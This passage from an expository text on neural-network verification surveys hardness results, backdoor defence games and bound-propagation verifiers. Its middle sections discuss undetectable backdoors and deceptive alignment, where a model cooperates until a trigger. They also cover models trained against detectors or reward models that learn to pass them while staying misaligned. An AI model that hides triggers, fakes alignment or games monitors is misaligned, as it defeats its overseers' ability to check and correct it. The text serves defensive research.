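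Verification is harder still when the weights are uncertain, for example because radiation or an attacker might slightly alter the stored numbers. Weights multiply the values passing through the network, so if both are unknown, the constraints contain products of unknowns and linear programming no longer applies. The problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks without ReLUs, which are otherwise easy to verify. All of these results concern the worst case, and Wurm notes that problems above NP may still have easy instances.

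### Whether trained networks resemble the worst case

Nobody trains networks to resemble those that encode 3-SAT formulas, so worst-case hardness may have little to do with ordinary networks. Programs routinely solve large 3-SAT formulas that arise in industry, even though the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues reported something similar for networks. Naive case-splitting did show exponential growth in practice and worked only for very small networks. But their own algorithm could ignore many of the ReLUs, and it proved several properties of the ACAS Xu prototypes, which were about ten times the size of any network that earlier methods had handled.

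Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that adding random noise to a network's weights does not, in general, make exact verification easy. Hard instances therefore do not always depend on weights lining up exactly. This differs from the simplex method for linear programs, which is slow on some contrived problems but fast on average once random noise has disturbed them. Theorists use that result to explain the method's speed.

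The proof uses a version of 3-SAT in which either some assignment satisfies all m clauses or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these cases apart is still NP-hard. Soltanalian encodes the formula in a network whose highest possible output is m/3 in the satisfiable case and at most 3m/10 in the other. A threshold halfway between these values is m/60, or about 0.017m, from each. The proof then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The resulting shift in the output also grows in proportion to m, but it averages at most about 0.009m, which is too small to reach the threshold. The chance that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8). So unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on noisy versions of every network.

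Networks that are hard to check are thus surrounded by other hard networks, which undermines the optimistic argument that hardness is fragile and would disappear under small changes. But the noise is added to a network built to be hard, and training starts from a different network. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

A better reason to expect some hard cases from ordinary training is that the task itself may be hard. Suppose a network learns to recognise correct solutions to a difficult puzzle. Checking whether any input makes it answer "correct" is then close to checking whether the puzzle has a solution, even if nobody designed the network to be hard to verify. The same network may still be easy to verify for robustness around a single input. Worst-case theorems rule out a verifier that is guaranteed to settle every specification quickly. How often verification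 succeeds on the networks people train has to be measured, and the answer will depend on the specification as much as on the network.

### Networks from a hostile maker

Arguments about typical networks don't help if whoever trained the network wants it to pass inspection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection of the finished network can find certain backdoors.

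The defender's position improves if the task is to judge a particular input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1 and belong to some known class:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
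3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw further examples from D.

A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

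It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x*. In the class of functions that answer 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who saw x* first could choose an f that answers 1 only at x* and an f* that answers 1 only at some other random input. The attacker would then have removed an existing backdoor instead of planting a new one.

Whichever pair the defender receives, the function outputs 1 at one random point and the input is an unrelated random point, so no strategy does noticeably better than random guessing. The attacker can't do this if the trigger is picked only after they have committed to f.

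### When defence is possible

If computing time is unlimited, defendability depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is about 1 minus a constant times ε times the VC dimension, and never falls below ½, which guessing achieves. The defence works by learning, and the number of examples needed to learn a function from the class also depends on the VC dimension.

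The defender draws a batch of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question. The defender repeats this with many batches, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the suspect function's own answer. Each batch has about 1/(5ε) examples, few enough that most batches contain no input on which f and f* differ, so the predictions follow the original function. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in ten million, a batch has about two million examples, and the defender wins about 99.8% of the time. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch this way because they contaminate fewer batches.

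The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever the class is efficiently PAC learnable, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm can almost always find a good approximation to any function in the class from random labelled examples. In an idealised model where programs can consult a shared random function, some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. Under cryptographic assumptions, the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. ReLU networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence works for networks with arbitrary weights either.

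Decision trees show how a defender can do better by looking at how a function reaches its answer. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the backdoor can change the answer on at most a fraction ε = 2⁻⁶⁰ of them. Every input that follows the trigger's path in both the original and the backdoored tree gets a changed answer. These inputs make up at least 2⁻ᵈ of the total, where d is the combined length of the two paths, so d must be at least 60. But a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more bits deep in the original tree, since each such leaf receives at most 2⁻³⁰ of the inputs. The trigger's path in the backdoored tree is therefore almost certainly longer than 30 bits. The defender only has to run the tree once on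 each input and flag any input whose path is longer than that.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence of this kind mechanistic, and they have few other examples. A similar defence for Boolean formulas, which flags inputs that send an unusual pattern of values to some gate, does not always work. Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor on a single input, even though every gate receives every pattern with probability at least 1/8 on a random input. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor, so a defence might have to simplify a formula before inspecting it.

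The game is meant partly as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates only when it detects signs of training. Here f is a cooperative model, f* the deceptive one, and x* an input on which it stops cooperating. Christiano and colleagues point out that the analogy is imperfect, because the trigger in the game is random and a deceptive model's triggers need not be. They also distrust defences based on learning in this setting, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic kind of concealment, but find it plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. Unlike the defender in the game, a developer checking its own model has the training data and a record of the whole training process.

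Even a successful defence of this kind is a monitor that has to run on every input, and its guarantee is probabilistic. It does not certify the network before anyone uses it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove or weaken a backdoor, even an undetectable one, using only the model's answers. The defender works out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers on other, random inputs.

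In the simplest case, the correct answers follow a linear function g, so g(x) = g(x + r) − g(r) for any r. A defender who wants the answer for x can choose r at random and query the model on x + r and r. In a suitable finite setting, each query is individually uniformly random, even if x is the trigger. If the model is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2ε, and repeating with new r reduces the risk. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the approach to functions that are only approximately linear or polynomial, and for another class they can produce an entire clean model.

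The guarantee holds whatever the attacker did to the model, as long as the true answers have this structure. This is an advantage when the structure is known, but nobody knows of a comparable identity for whether a photograph shows a pedestrian or whether a piece of code is safe to run.

Other backdoors can be reconstructed because of how they were installed. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the network learns from those examples which inputs are triggers, then the training procedure is an algorithm for learning the trigger rule, and a defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can run it too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that no efficient defender could learn. In experiments on four language models with 7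 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

The theorem does not cover attackers who can alter a network by other means. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers, which a defender with only the finished weights may not have.

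## What a verifier promises when it may answer "unknown"

The main reply to the impossibility arguments is to give up completeness. A developer runs a sound verifier on each trained network, deploys the network if the answer is "verified", and otherwise discards it and trains another. Some discarded networks may have been safe, but the developer never has to find out which, because only the deployed network needs a correct verdict.

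### What each answer establishes

"Verified" means the property holds for every input in the specification's set. This conclusion doesn't depend on who trained the network or on how likely it was to be safe, so it holds even if the network's maker was hostile. It doesn't cover other inputs or other properties, and it is valid only if the verifier's code is correct and accounts for rounding.

"Violated" means at least one permitted input breaks the property. Anyone who has that input can confirm the violation by running the network on it. A single counterexample doesn't show how often the network fails, and the failure may be harmless if the specification was stricter than necessary.

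"Unknown" means only that the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample with the method and time it had. The crude verifier for the two-pixel network answers "unknown" both at ε = 0.1, where the property holds, and at ε = 0.2, where it fails.

An "unknown" can raise or lower the chance that a network is safe, depending on how often the verifier certifies safe networks and how often it finds counterexamples for unsafe ones. Suppose 10% of candidate networks are safe and the verifier certifies half of the safe ones. If it never finds counterexamples, then out of every 100 candidates, 5 safe and 90 unsafe networks get the answer "unknown", so a network with that answer has about a 5% chance of being safe. If it finds counterexamples for 80% of the unsafe networks, only 18 unsafe networks get "unknown" along with the 5 safe ones, and the chance is about 22%. Soundness doesn't guarantee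 either rate, so a cautious developer doesn't deploy a network on an "unknown".

### Why abstaining avoids Rice's theorem

A sound verifier certifies only safe programs. Rice's theorem implies that it can't certify all of them, but it may still certify a large share.

In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018) study verifiers for computer programs in general. Their verifier takes a program and an assertion about it and answers "true" or "don't know". They prove a version of Rice's theorem in which no sound verifier of this kind can prove every true assertion if the assertions concern what programs compute and are not all trivial.

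For any non-trivial safety property of this kind, a sound verifier must miss infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, adding a list of them would produce a verifier that recognises exactly the safe programs, which is impossible. Cousot and colleagues take a program for which the assertion is true but the verifier answers "unknown", and define a new verifier that answers "true" for that program and otherwise agrees with the old one. The new verifier is still sound, so every such verifier can be improved. In practice, someone must first prove that the missed program is safe.

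Programmers already work with checkers that have this limitation. A type checker rejects code that might combine data in nonsensical ways, such as adding a number to a piece of text. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives the example of a function that applies its input to itself. Common type systems reject this function, even though it runs without error when its input is a function that returns whatever it receives. Programmers usually respond by rewriting the code. A verifier for feed-forward networks abstains because computing time is limited, not because the question is undecidable.

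### Harmless programs that a given verifier cannot certify

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem about AI systems that may answer "don't know" can be read as a method for finding such gaps. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (FORC 2026), the published version of their preprint, uses "accurate" in place of "safe" and "human-level reasoning" in place of "AGI", but accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning remain incompatible. The result holds whether or not people have good reason to trust the system.

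The published version extends the result from halting to harm. Let A be a verifier that always finishes and never does anything harmful. Let R be a program that runs A to check whether R is harmless, and does something harmful only if A outputs "harmless". As in the halting case, if A is accurate, R is harmless but A can't certify that it is. If A is inaccurate, R may be harmful, and people who trust A may be wrong about R.

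One can train a new verifier A′ to certify R, which still consults the old verifier A. But someone can then write a program R′ that consults A′ in the same way. As Panigrahy and Sharan point out, A′ then has the same problem with R′ that A had with R.

Tolerating some error doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose A's answers can be random, and the probability that it answers "halts" must be either zero or within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that queries A about itself many times to estimate whether A answers "halts" more than half the time. If the estimate is above half, the program runs forever; otherwise it halts. Any positive probability of answering "halts" would then be wrong by more than 0.25, so A can never answer "halts", even though the program halts with probability at least 0.99.

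Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system with these limits could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. Their theorem shows only that each verifier misses at least one program, so it doesn't limit the share of ordinary systems that a verifier can certify.

### What discarding networks costs

A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound, as Cousot and colleagues remark, but useless. A verifier's usefulness depends on the share c of safe systems that it certifies. If a share s of trained candidates is safe, a sound verifier certifies a share p = s × c of all candidates, and a developer has to train 1/p candidates on average to get one certified. With s = 10% and c = 50%, p is 5% and the average is 20, but the developer has about one chance in twenty of needing more than 58.

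A developer can measure p but not c, because nobody knows how many of the discarded networks were safe. Counterexamples put a lower bound on c by showing that some of those networks were unsafe. If 40% of candidates come back "verified", 35% "violated" and 25% "unknown", then at most 65% are safe, so the verifier certifies at least 40/65, or about 62%, of the safe ones.

Training 20 candidates may cost very little for small networks but be unaffordable for the largest. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses $10 billion per training run as an illustration. At that price, 20 runs would cost $200 billion, and the post assumes that organisations might tolerate discarding only several candidates.

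The average of 1/p also assumes that each candidate has the same chance of passing, independently of the others. But candidates from one developer share methods, data and mistakes. Suppose the 5% reflects a 50% chance that the developer's method yields a verifiable network one time in ten and a 50% chance that it never does. After 20 failures in a row, the next candidate has about a 1% chance of passing, and the developer should probably change the method.

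Requiring soundness can also cause many needless rejections if the checker has to learn from examples. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses how verifiers can learn to judge written chains of reasoning. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate verifiers is correct, and the learner finds out after each judgement whether it was right. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates can eliminate at least half of them after every mistake, so it makes at most about 10 mistakes. A learner that must never accept faulty reasoning can accept only what all remaining candidates accept. In the worst case, each needless rejection eliminates just one candidate, so the learner makes 999 needless rejections.

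### When "verified" is sometimes wrong

Many checks for large networks are tests that an unsafe network can pass. Suppose again that 10% of candidates are safe and half of the safe ones pass, but that 1% of unsafe ones also pass. Of every 1,000 candidates, 50 safe and 9 unsafe ones pass, so the probability that a passing network is safe is 50/59, or about 85%. If 10% of unsafe candidates pass instead, 90 unsafe ones pass, and the probability falls to 50/140, or about 36%.

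| Unsafe candidates that pass | Passing networks that are safe | Candidates trained per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (sound) | 100% | 20 |
| 1% | about 85% | about 17 |
| 10% | about 36% | about 7 |

A worse checker passes more candidates, so a developer who judges checkers by how rarely they hold up a release would prefer the worst of these three.

The odds that a passing network is safe equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate among safe networks divided by the pass rate among unsafe ones. In the middle row, passing the test raises the odds from 1:9 to 50:9. If only 1% of candidates were safe to begin with, a network that passed the same checker would have a 34% probability of being safe. With a sound verifier, the probability that a passing network is safe does not depend on the starting odds.

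### Selecting with a detector and training against it

These figures assume that the candidates have not been adapted to the checker. Matt MacDermott's post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares two ways of using a fallible test. In his example, 10% of the available training ideas produce an aligned model, 90% of aligned models pass the test, and 90% of misaligned models fail it. The test is also easy to circumvent, because every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes.

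A developer could penalize a model during training for failing the test. A small change in the weights is then enough to make a misaligned model pass while remaining misaligned. MacDermott therefore expects about a 10% chance that the final model is aligned, the same as without the test. He presents this outcome as likely, not proven, because it depends on the path that training takes.

Alternatively, the developer could keep the test until the end, discard any model that fails, and try another idea at random. The final model is then a random draw from the models that pass, 50% of which are aligned. MacDermott compares this to finding a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a phrase. Announcing the phrase and a prize in advance would let anybody look up the translation.

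In practice, developers use the results of earlier attempts to choose what to try next, which can gradually fit their methods to the test. MacDermott acknowledges this but says that in ordinary machine learning it is a much smaller problem than training directly on the test.

Testing candidates until one passes also weakens a fallible test when the candidates share a common flaw. Suppose the developer uses the checker that passes half of safe networks and 1% of unsafe ones, and the developer's methods are equally likely to produce safe networks 20% of the time or never. If the first candidate passes, it is about 85% likely to be safe. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass even if no candidate is ever safe. A candidate that passes after 30 others have failed is only about 30% likely to be safe, because the failures are evidence that the methods don't work.

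*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, disputes that keeping a test out of training is always better. Training on a test may reduce the likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the prior odds that a candidate is aligned, and the final odds are the product of the two. In MacDermott's example, if training on the test raised the share of aligned candidates from 10% to 60% and made every model pass, 60% of the passing models would be aligned, compared with 50% when the test is kept out of training. The reply suggests that this could happen if a test shapes a model early in training, before the model can fake the answers.

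There is some evidence both for and against training on a test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post about training models against programs that read their written reasoning, argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce it, and considers current language models fairly well aligned in some important ways. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that developers limit how long they train a model against a reward model, the network that scores its answers, because with longer training the model finds flaws in the scoring. The 60% example only illustrates the arithmetic. Whether training on a given test helps has to be measured with other tests not used in training.

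MacDermott's own method also achieves little if few models are aligned to begin with. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing three independent detectors like the one in his main example would raise the probability of alignment from 10% to almost 99%, but detectors that look for similar signs tend to miss the same models.

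If a sound verifier answers "verified" for a network, the network has the property, however hard it was trained to get that answer. But training can still exploit any difference between the property and safety.

### Whether large networks would ever pass

The strategy fails if p is close to zero, and critics expect p to be that low for large networks. Bounds on a network's output tend to loosen as they pass through more layers, and the number of cases to split grows with the number of neurons. A developer could then discard network after network without learning whether any was safe.

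*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues from computational hardness that no general procedure is likely to certify alignment under open-ended conditions, but it concedes that particular restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify.

Conventional software offers an encouraging precedent. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) tried to prove that a control program of 132,000 lines never commits errors such as dividing by zero. Their analyser raises an alarm wherever it can't prove an operation safe, so each alarm amounts to an "unknown". They developed it on a program that had run for ten years without such an error, so nearly all alarms had to be false. The original analyser raised 1,200 alarms. They traced alarms to their causes and added the missing kinds of reasoning, which reduced the number to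 11, and to 3 for some versions of the program. A full analysis took 1 hour and 40 minutes.

This success depended on conditions that don't hold for large networks. The program belonged to a narrow family, and a tool had generated most of its code from engineers' diagrams. When the analyser raised an alarm, specialists could read the code, see why the operation was safe, and extend the analyser to use that kind of argument. One improvement often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms. Nobody can read a large network's weights the way specialists read that code, so it is much harder to tell what a failed proof is missing.

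Measurements could settle the question for a given specification and training method. Researchers would have to fix the specification and the time limit in advance, train many networks of increasing size, and report how often the verifier returns each answer. They should also check whether extra computing time changes "unknown" to "verified" or "violated", or leaves it unchanged. If the share of "verified" answers stays high as the networks grow, the objection is wrong for that specification. A high share would prove very little if almost any network meets the specification.

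Measuring p is hard to afford for the largest models. If none of 30 networks passes, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 10%, and developers are unlikely to train 30 frontier models for that result. Researchers will have to extrapolate p at that size from smaller networks.

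## How verifiers bound what a network can output

How often a sound verifier returns "unknown" depends mostly on how tightly it can bound the network's output. Tighter bounds take more time and memory, so the leading verifiers start with bounds that need little computation and do more work only where those fail. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks first a verifier called α,β-CROWN, whose core methods date from 2018 to 2021.

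A network with a single input x between −1 and 1 is enough to show how these methods work. Its output is

w = ReLU(x) − x/2,

and the property to prove is w ≥ −0.1. The property is true, because w equals x/2 when x is positive and −x/2 when x is negative, so w never falls below 0.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation finds a lowest and a highest possible value for each number in the network, one layer at a time. Suppose a linear layer computes y = Wx + b, and the incoming numbers have lower limits l and upper limits u. Let W⁺ be the table of weights with zeros in place of the negative entries, and W⁻ the table with zeros in place of the positive ones. Then y lies between

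W⁺l + W⁻u + b  and  W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

To find the lower limit, a verifier multiplies positive weights by the smallest possible inputs and negative weights by the largest, then adds the results. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. The whole process takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and x lies between −1 and 1. The output layer gives them weights of 1 and −½, so the limits for w are 0 − ½ = −0.5 and 1 + ½ = 1.5. Since −0.5 is below −0.1, the answer is "unknown". For w to reach −0.5, ReLU(x) would have to be 0 while x is 1, which is impossible because ReLU(1) = 1. The method cannot exclude this case because it stores only two limits for each number and does not record that ReLU(x) depends on x.

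The result also depends on how the network computes its function. A network that computes ½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(−x) has the same output as the previous network for every x, but its interval bounds are 0 and 1, which prove the property.

The error compounds with depth. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a layer takes two numbers x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and outputs their sum and difference. Both outputs lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds these outputs, the result is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4, which is twice as wide. Every further pair of such layers doubles this factor, so after 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that suitable training can make interval bounds tight, although they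 can be quite weak for networks in general.

### Two lines around each ReLU

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds a network's output by linear functions of the input instead of by constants. This preserves the dependence on the input that interval bounds lose. Linear layers need no approximation, so all the error comes from approximating the ReLUs.

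Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns z, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. In either case CROWN uses the exact function. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is undecided, and CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin with slope α. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

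CROWN then works backwards from the output. It first writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. For a lower bound, it replaces each undecided neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each one that has a negative weight with its upper line, since these replacements can only reduce the sum. The result is a linear function of the layer before. Repeating the step layer by layer eventually gives a linear function a·x + c of the network's input. If each input can move by at most ε from x₀, the lowest value of this function is

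a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

The verifier computes the limits l and u for a hidden neuron by the same procedure, treating that neuron as the output. For m layers of n neurons each, the total computation grows in proportion to m²n³, so doubling the width of every layer multiplies it by eight. Zhang and colleagues could bound the outputs of a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

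For the two-pixel network with ε = 0.1, both neurons are always active. CROWN therefore adds x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ to get 2x₁, and its lower bound is 1.6 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.4. This is above 1.3, so CROWN proves the property for which the interval verifier returned "unknown". CROWN succeeds for every ε below 0.15, the true limit, while the interval verifier succeeds only below 0.075.

CROWN does less well on w. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (x + 1)/2, so w is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 0.5, which is exact. The lower line gives

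w ≥ αx − x/2 = (α − ½)x,

and the lowest value of this over the permitted inputs is −|α − ½|. CROWN's rule sets α to 1, which gives −0.5, and a slope of 0 gives −0.5 as well. The limits are now −0.5 and 0.5, and the answer is still "unknown".

### Adjustable slopes

With a slope of ½, the lower line cancels −x/2. The lower bound is then 0, which proves the property. Any slope from 0.4 to 0.6 would also prove it.

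Fast-Lin, an older method, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. That slope is ½ here, so Fast-Lin would have proved the property that CROWN fails to prove. A fixed rule can choose the wrong slope for a particular neuron even if it works well on most. On the larger networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, CROWN could still certify changes up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could.

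Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore let the verifier search for good slopes, a method now known as α-CROWN. It adjusts all the slopes in small steps that raise the lower bound, much as training adjusts weights to reduce errors. In the example, a search that starts at α = 1 raises the bound by reducing α towards ½. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without causing a false "verified", though a poor result leads to an "unknown". The search can also adjust the slopes used to compute the limits of hidden neurons, whereas a standard linear program takes those limits as fixed.

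Even with the best slopes, the bounds can be loose. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) and the output is their difference, which is always 0. The lower bound uses the lower line for one neuron and the upper line for the other, giving αx − (x + 1)/2, whose minimum is at most −0.5 for every α. The method bounds each neuron separately, so it cannot use the fact that the two neurons are always equal.

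Other relaxations constrain several neurons together. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) used one based on semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming, for networks with one hidden layer. Such methods can give tighter bounds but are often slow. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported a running time of two to three hours per property on a graphics processor (GPU) for one semidefinite verifier for deeper networks.

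Looseness also builds up across layers in CROWN, though usually more slowly than with intervals. If a neuron's input lies between −r and r, the upper line is r/2 too high at zero. Wide limits in one layer therefore cause larger errors, which widen the limits in the next layer and leave more of its neurons undecided. To measure how much the limits of hidden neurons matter, Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed some of them with intervals instead of CROWN. On digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, the output bounds shifted by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. The bounds were still sound, but those for the deeper network were far too loose to be useful.

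### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are inconclusive, a verifier can split the problem into cases. In the example, it separately considers x ≥ 0, where w = x/2, and x < 0, where w = −x/2. In both cases w is never negative, so the property holds.

Branch and bound applies this idea to a whole network. The verifier picks an undecided neuron and creates two subproblems, one where the neuron's input is at least 0 and one where it is negative. The neuron is linear in both. The verifier closes a subproblem if the bounds prove the property there, and otherwise splits another neuron. The answer is "verified" once every subproblem is closed, or "violated" if the verifier finds a counterexample in any of them. The order of the splits affects the running time, so verifiers estimate which split would improve the bounds most. If time runs out, the lowest bound among the remaining subproblems is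 still a valid bound for the whole problem.

Bound propagation has trouble using the condition that defines a subproblem. In the subproblem x ≥ 0, CROWN correctly replaces ReLU(x) with x and gets w = x/2. But it then minimises x/2 over the full range from −1 to 1, which gives −0.5 again. In this example, one could shorten the input range to [0, 1]. But for a neuron deep inside a network, the condition involves many inputs and does not correspond to a shorter range for any of them.

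β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, builds the condition into the function it minimises. In the case x ≥ 0, it chooses a number β ≥ 0 and minimises

x/2 − βx

over the full range. Because βx cannot be negative when x ≥ 0, subtracting it can only lower the function on the inputs that matter, so the minimum is a valid lower bound for this case. The minimum is −|½ − β|, and β = ½ raises it to 0. The verifier searches for good values of β in the same way as it searches for good slopes.

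The same technique detects subproblems that contain no inputs. Suppose earlier splits require both x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ 0. The corresponding terms are β(0.5 − x) and βx, which sum to 0.5β. The lower bound can therefore rise without limit as β grows, which shows that no input meets both conditions. CROWN alone cannot detect such contradictions, so Xu and colleagues had to use linear programs to find them. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is both sound and complete.

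Splitting can let a verifier prove robustness for many more inputs. On one small digit classifier, CROWN alone proved robustness for 1% of 200 test images, taking about 0.1 seconds per image. β-CROWN, which adds splitting, proved it for 70.5%, taking about 21 seconds per image. No verifier could have exceeded 76.5%, because the network misclassified the other images or an attack had found counterexamples for them.

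The number of subproblems can double with every split, so a network with k undecided neurons may need up to 2ᵏ subproblems. Because exact verification is NP-complete, a cleverer choice of splits is unlikely to avoid exponential growth on every network. In practice, the bounds often settle a subproblem long before all its neurons are decided. On one classifier of small colour photographs, β-CROWN needed an average of about 208,000 subproblems and two minutes per property, and it reached the one-hour limit on 3% of the properties. A deeper classifier of the same kind needed only 41 subproblems on average, so size alone does not determine the difficulty. At the first classifier's rate of about 1,800 subproblems per second, checking all 2⁴⁰ subproblems for 40 undecided neurons would take about 20 years.

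Older verifiers solved a linear program for each subproblem. On the first of these classifiers, one such verifier examined only about 1,000 subproblems on average but took nearly 40 minutes and timed out on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN is faster mainly because its calculations run on a GPU, which can handle thousands of subproblems at once.

### Memory

Computing bounds on a GPU is fast but takes a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured how much, and tried to reduce the load on each GPU by sharding, which means dividing large tables of numbers among several GPUs. Their widest network had a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and about a billion weights. The weights took up about 4 GB, but CROWN's calculation on a batch of 2,048 inputs peaked at nearly 27 GB because it also stores the coefficients of its linear bounds. Splitting both the weights and the coefficients between two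 GPUs reduced the peak to 13.5 GB on each. This test measured only memory, not whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything.

For deeper networks, this form of sharding makes computing CROWN's limits for hidden neurons resource-intensive. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals there instead, which shifted the bounds by up to 792. Their alternative divides only the weights for storage and reassembles each layer's weights just before using them. This left the bounds identical to the last bit and cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks.

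Neither result helps much with branch and bound, where the adjustable slopes use most of the memory. The verifier stores a separate set of neuron slopes for each subproblem in a batch. A six-layer digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights needed about 1.5 GB for a batch of 4,096 subproblems, and sharding the weights did not reduce this. Smaller batches lower peak memory use (to about 0.2 GB for 512 subproblems) but make less use of the GPU. A small image transformer with 75,000 weights, or 0.3 MB, needed about 1 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest sharding the slopes next, but all their experiments used only two GPUs, and the weights of a large language model alone can fill several.

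### What transformers add

An ordinary ReLU network multiplies uncertain numbers only by fixed weights, but transformers, the networks behind most language models, also multiply and divide uncertain numbers by one another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed the first verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*.

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each position in the text, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query at one position by the key at another, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average the values. If the input can vary, every number in these products can vary too.

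Shi and colleagues use a plane to bound the product of a query entry q and a key entry k from below. If both entries lie between −1 and 1, then (q + 1)(k + 1) cannot be negative, so qk is at least −q − k − 1. This bound is exact when either entry is −1, but at q = k = 1 it gives −3, while the true product is 1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) adds a second lower bound, the plane q + k − 1, which is exact at q = k = 1 but gives −3 at q = k = −1.

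Taking the larger of the two planes at each point gives a better bound, but that bound is not linear, and tracking both planes for every product would require exponentially many combinations. Liu and colleagues instead write the larger plane with a ReLU, as max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), so that the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN also apply to products. A slope of ½ gives the average of the two planes, which here is the constant −1 and is at most 2 below the true product.

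Softmax causes similar trouble because each score appears in both the numerator and the denominator. With two scores s₁ and s₂, the first weight is e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂). If both scores lie between −1 and 1, the weight is between about 0.12 and 0.88. Bounding the numerator and the denominator separately gives a range of about 0.07 to 3.7, even though no weight can exceed 1. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives bounds for the function as a whole. Verifiers using these bounds certified more inputs than they did with earlier bounds, for both image and text classifiers.

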